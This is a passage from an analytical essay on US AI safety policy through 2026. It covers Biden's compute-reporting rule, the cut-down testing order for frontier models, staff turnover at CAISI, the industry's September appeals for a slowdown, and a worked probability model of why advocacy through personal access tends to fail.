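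An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Suppose a developer has 20,000 of them and uses 40 per cent of their capacity, which is a realistic share. The time needed to reach the threshold is:

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about a fifth of the threshold. The rule therefore probably covered no model on sale when Biden signed the order, and was meant for the next generation.

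The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024. The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company delayed or changed a model because of them. The order gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release. Separately, the US AI Safety Institute examined one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic before release in late 2024, under voluntary agreements with the companies.

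Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as his party's platform had promised. The duty to report had lasted less than fifteen months. BIS had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finished it. A finished rule would have been slower to remove, because repealing a rule normally takes the same formal process as making one.

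Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, which carries a report by the news agency AFP, calls Biden's approach light-touch and says it fell well short of what many experts had wanted. Parts of it survived, though. The institute kept testing models under its new name, CAISI. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations reappeared in a 2025 California law, where it helps decide which developers have safety duties. No president can revoke that law by signing an order, although Congress could override it.

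### The testing order that Trump refused to sign

The Trump administration openly scorned this kind of policy at first, but Claude Mythos Preview changed some officials' minds in the spring of 2026. By May they had a draft order under which developers would voluntarily give the government their most powerful models up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency would run classified tests, and the Treasury would organise information sharing between AI companies and the people who defend banks and other critical systems, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. A former official told CyberScoop that government testers had previously needed a lot of help from the companies but now felt ready to examine a model on their own.

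Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May, but he cancelled the ceremony when some of the executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington. He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker", as quoted in Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*, and that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

David Sacks had apparently changed Trump's mind. Sacks had left his job as the president's AI adviser in March, but three officials had still briefed him on the draft, and he had indicated that he could accept it. Late on Wednesday he began to object that a voluntary review might become mandatory in practice and that a later administration could abuse it. The next morning he called Trump without telling the White House officials or his own staff, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which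 summarises reports by Politico and the Washington Post.

The Post also said that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called Trump to argue against the order. Musk denied this, writing that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) nevertheless presents all three calls as fact.

The evidence about Sacks is good for a case of private contact. Trump had a text ready to sign, Sacks raised a specific objection, and within hours Trump cancelled the signing and gave a similar reason in public. The main weakness is that the account came from White House officials whose work Sacks had just blocked. They had reason to blame an outsider rather than admit they had misjudged the president.

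Trump privately signed a new version on 2 June, with a testing period of up to 30 days, though some companies had wanted 14. A source cited by Tech Times credited Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, with the shorter period, the voluntary approach and the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. But the draft that Trump refused to sign was already voluntary and ruled out licensing. Sacks may have won those points earlier, since Engadget reports that the first version would have compelled companies to share their models.

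The loss of 60 days may matter less than it seems. Officials let OpenAI make GPT-5.6 Sol generally available after a 13-day preview, so a month could be enough to test whether a model can break into computers. A month is much less adequate for finding a fault that appears only rarely or after weeks of use. The order is voluntary, so a company can offer fewer than 30 days or none.

Supporters of testing still got part of what they wanted. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, described even the weaker text as a sharp change of policy. OpenAI's chief lobbyist had broadly supported the earlier draft, and Anthropic had worked with several departments on the approach. Both probably helped, but officials had heard warnings about dangerous models for years, and Mythos, which was new in April, gave them a reason to listen.

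Sacks had no formal authority over the order, and its drafters had consulted him. He got his way because he could reach Trump after everyone else had finished. A group can spend months persuading officials and still lose its main achievement if a friend of the president calls him last.

### Advisers who leave

Each departure from a senior post forces companies and advocates to start again with somebody new.

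| Post | Changes |
|---|---|
| President's AI adviser | David Sacks left in March 2026. Jay Clayton took over in October. |
| Director of CAISI | Elizabeth Kelly left in February 2025. Collin Burns lasted four days in spring 2026, and Chris Fall from April to July. Arvind Raman then took over as acting director. |
| National cyber director | Trump replaced Sean Cairncross in November 2026. Clayton is doing the job until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies. |
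| Director of CISA | The Senate has confirmed nobody in Trump's second term. His first nominee withdrew in April 2026, and he named another in November. |

The changes at CAISI are the most relevant to safety testing. Burns was reportedly removed over his past work at Anthropic, which makes it harder to staff a competent testing office, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at a frontier AI company.

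Fall's departure may be less significant. The Commerce Department gave no reason for it, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. But *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official who said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. Raman was already running NIST, CAISI's parent agency, when he took on CAISI as well.

Clayton holds three posts. He is director of national intelligence and chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and a White House official told MeriTalk for *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* that he would also run the cyber office while Davies awaits Senate confirmation. A company that can reach Clayton can raise almost any question about AI security with one person, but he has less time for each visitor. CISA has gone so long without a confirmed director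 that its acting head was nearing the legal limit on his time in the role, according to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*.

Turnover affects some people more than others. Hindustan Times lists Sacks as an outside participant in the task force, so he kept a formal role after leaving the government. His access depends more on his relationship with Trump than on any post. An expert who knows only the director of CAISI has to find a new contact when the director leaves.

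The task force may give other people some access. Fortune reported that Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. A group without friends in the White House could at least put its case on record, though consultation gives much less access than being able to phone the president.

### The appeals of September 2026

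In September 2026 several of the most influential people in the industry asked for a slowdown, which Trump did not want. Amodei had already complained in June that politics was slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. On 12 September he went further and called on the leading companies to slow down.

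His new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Rival chief executives rarely ask for the same restraint, and in this case it would have restricted all three men's companies.

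Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also had lunch with Trump at the White House on 29 September. Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson were there too, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Altman was not on its guest list, but he discussed safety on television the same day.

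At another event before lunch, Trump had already rejected calls for guardrails and said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. He described a race with China that would have only one winner. After lunch he praised the companies' "self-policing" and announced the voluntary accord.

Amodei's three proposals fared differently.

The proposal to admit outside evaluators came closest to success and needed the president least. Anthropic promised to admit them without waiting for the government, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The accord also includes an external audit, but it lets each company choose its auditor and does not require that anyone work inside the company.

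**Coordination on pace.** The signatories agreed to meet about standards, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they may develop or release models. They most needed the government's help with this, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals, and competitors that privately agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Neither the accord nor Trump's public remarks offered them any protection.

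**International cooperation.** The United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents during Xi Jinping's visit, in the week before the lunch. Governments usually prepare such agreements well in advance, so an essay published less than two weeks earlier probably had little to do with it. Trump also played down the agreement, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

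The executives therefore got a meeting and a document, but no slowdown in the industry. Their access may have been strong but not exclusive. Huang and Zuckerberg, who had both played down fears of runaway AI, were at the same table. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left, and Zuckerberg had drafted the text under discussion. Trump could sign it without giving up anything he wanted, whereas a slowdown would have contradicted what he had said that morning.

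Two and a half weeks is very little time to change a president's mind, so this may have been too short a test of the appeal. Nobody outside the room knows what Amodei asked for over lunch, and Trump might not have brought the executives together without the appeal and the incidents behind it. But in the following weeks, he and his advisers gave little sign of moving towards a slowdown. In mid-October Clayton told CNBC that the country had to "stay on the cutting edge" because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had serious technical abilities of their own, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*. Clayton had recently cited the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, accused of hiding a recording device in the company's office, as a reason to win the race.

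Some slowing happened without him. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before the lunch, and Altman said that pacing sometimes meant "not training a model". A company's leaders can order such a pause in a day, but they cannot order a competitor to join it.

### Why a chain of likely steps often fails

Someone who wants a safer policy through personal access needs several things to go right in turn. The following chances are invented, and each assumes that the previous steps have succeeded:

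1. An adviser or executive gets a serious hearing from someone who can decide: 0.5.
2. That person agrees to the request: 0.4.
3. The decision survives objections from other officials and companies: 0.5.
4. The policy lasts long enough to change what developers do: 0.5.

The chance that all four happen is:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 per cent

No single step looks hopeless, but the whole effort has only a 5 per cent chance of success. If the adviser were certain to get a hearing, the first figure would rise to 1, but the overall chance would rise only to 10 per cent. Raising the last figure to 1, for instance by getting the policy into a statute, would help just as much.

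Opponents have an easier task, because they need to block only one step. Biden's reporting rule got through the first three steps and ended at the fourth. The 90-day testing period failed at the third, when the drafters had almost finished.

The calculation counts each attempt as a complete success or a complete failure, which undervalues partial successes. Supporters of testing got 30 days instead of 90, and Biden's advisers left an institute and a threshold that outlasted their order. A failed attempt may also produce a draft that officials can use when they want one after the next incident.

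A 5 per cent chance of success may also be well worth paying for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an effort costs $2 million in salaries and travel, and that success would prevent $100 million of harm. The expected benefit is $5 million, more than twice the cost. A pandemic or a major attack on the banking system would do far more than $100 million of harm, so even a much smaller chance of preventing one would justify the effort.

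That reply is correct but leaves out the attempts that make matters worse. A badly judged approach can persuade officials that safety is a rival company's sales pitch, or provoke an opponent who had not been paying attention. If 4 per cent of attempts each caused $100 million of harm, the expected benefit would fall from $5 million to $1 million, which is less than the cost of the effort.

Repeated attempts improve the odds only if they can fail for different reasons. If ten independent efforts each had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But the efforts are not independent if all ten groups take their case to the same president and meet the same objection about China. A group that goes to a state legislature or a company's board instead may have no better chance, but one phone call to the president is much less likely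 to defeat its effort.
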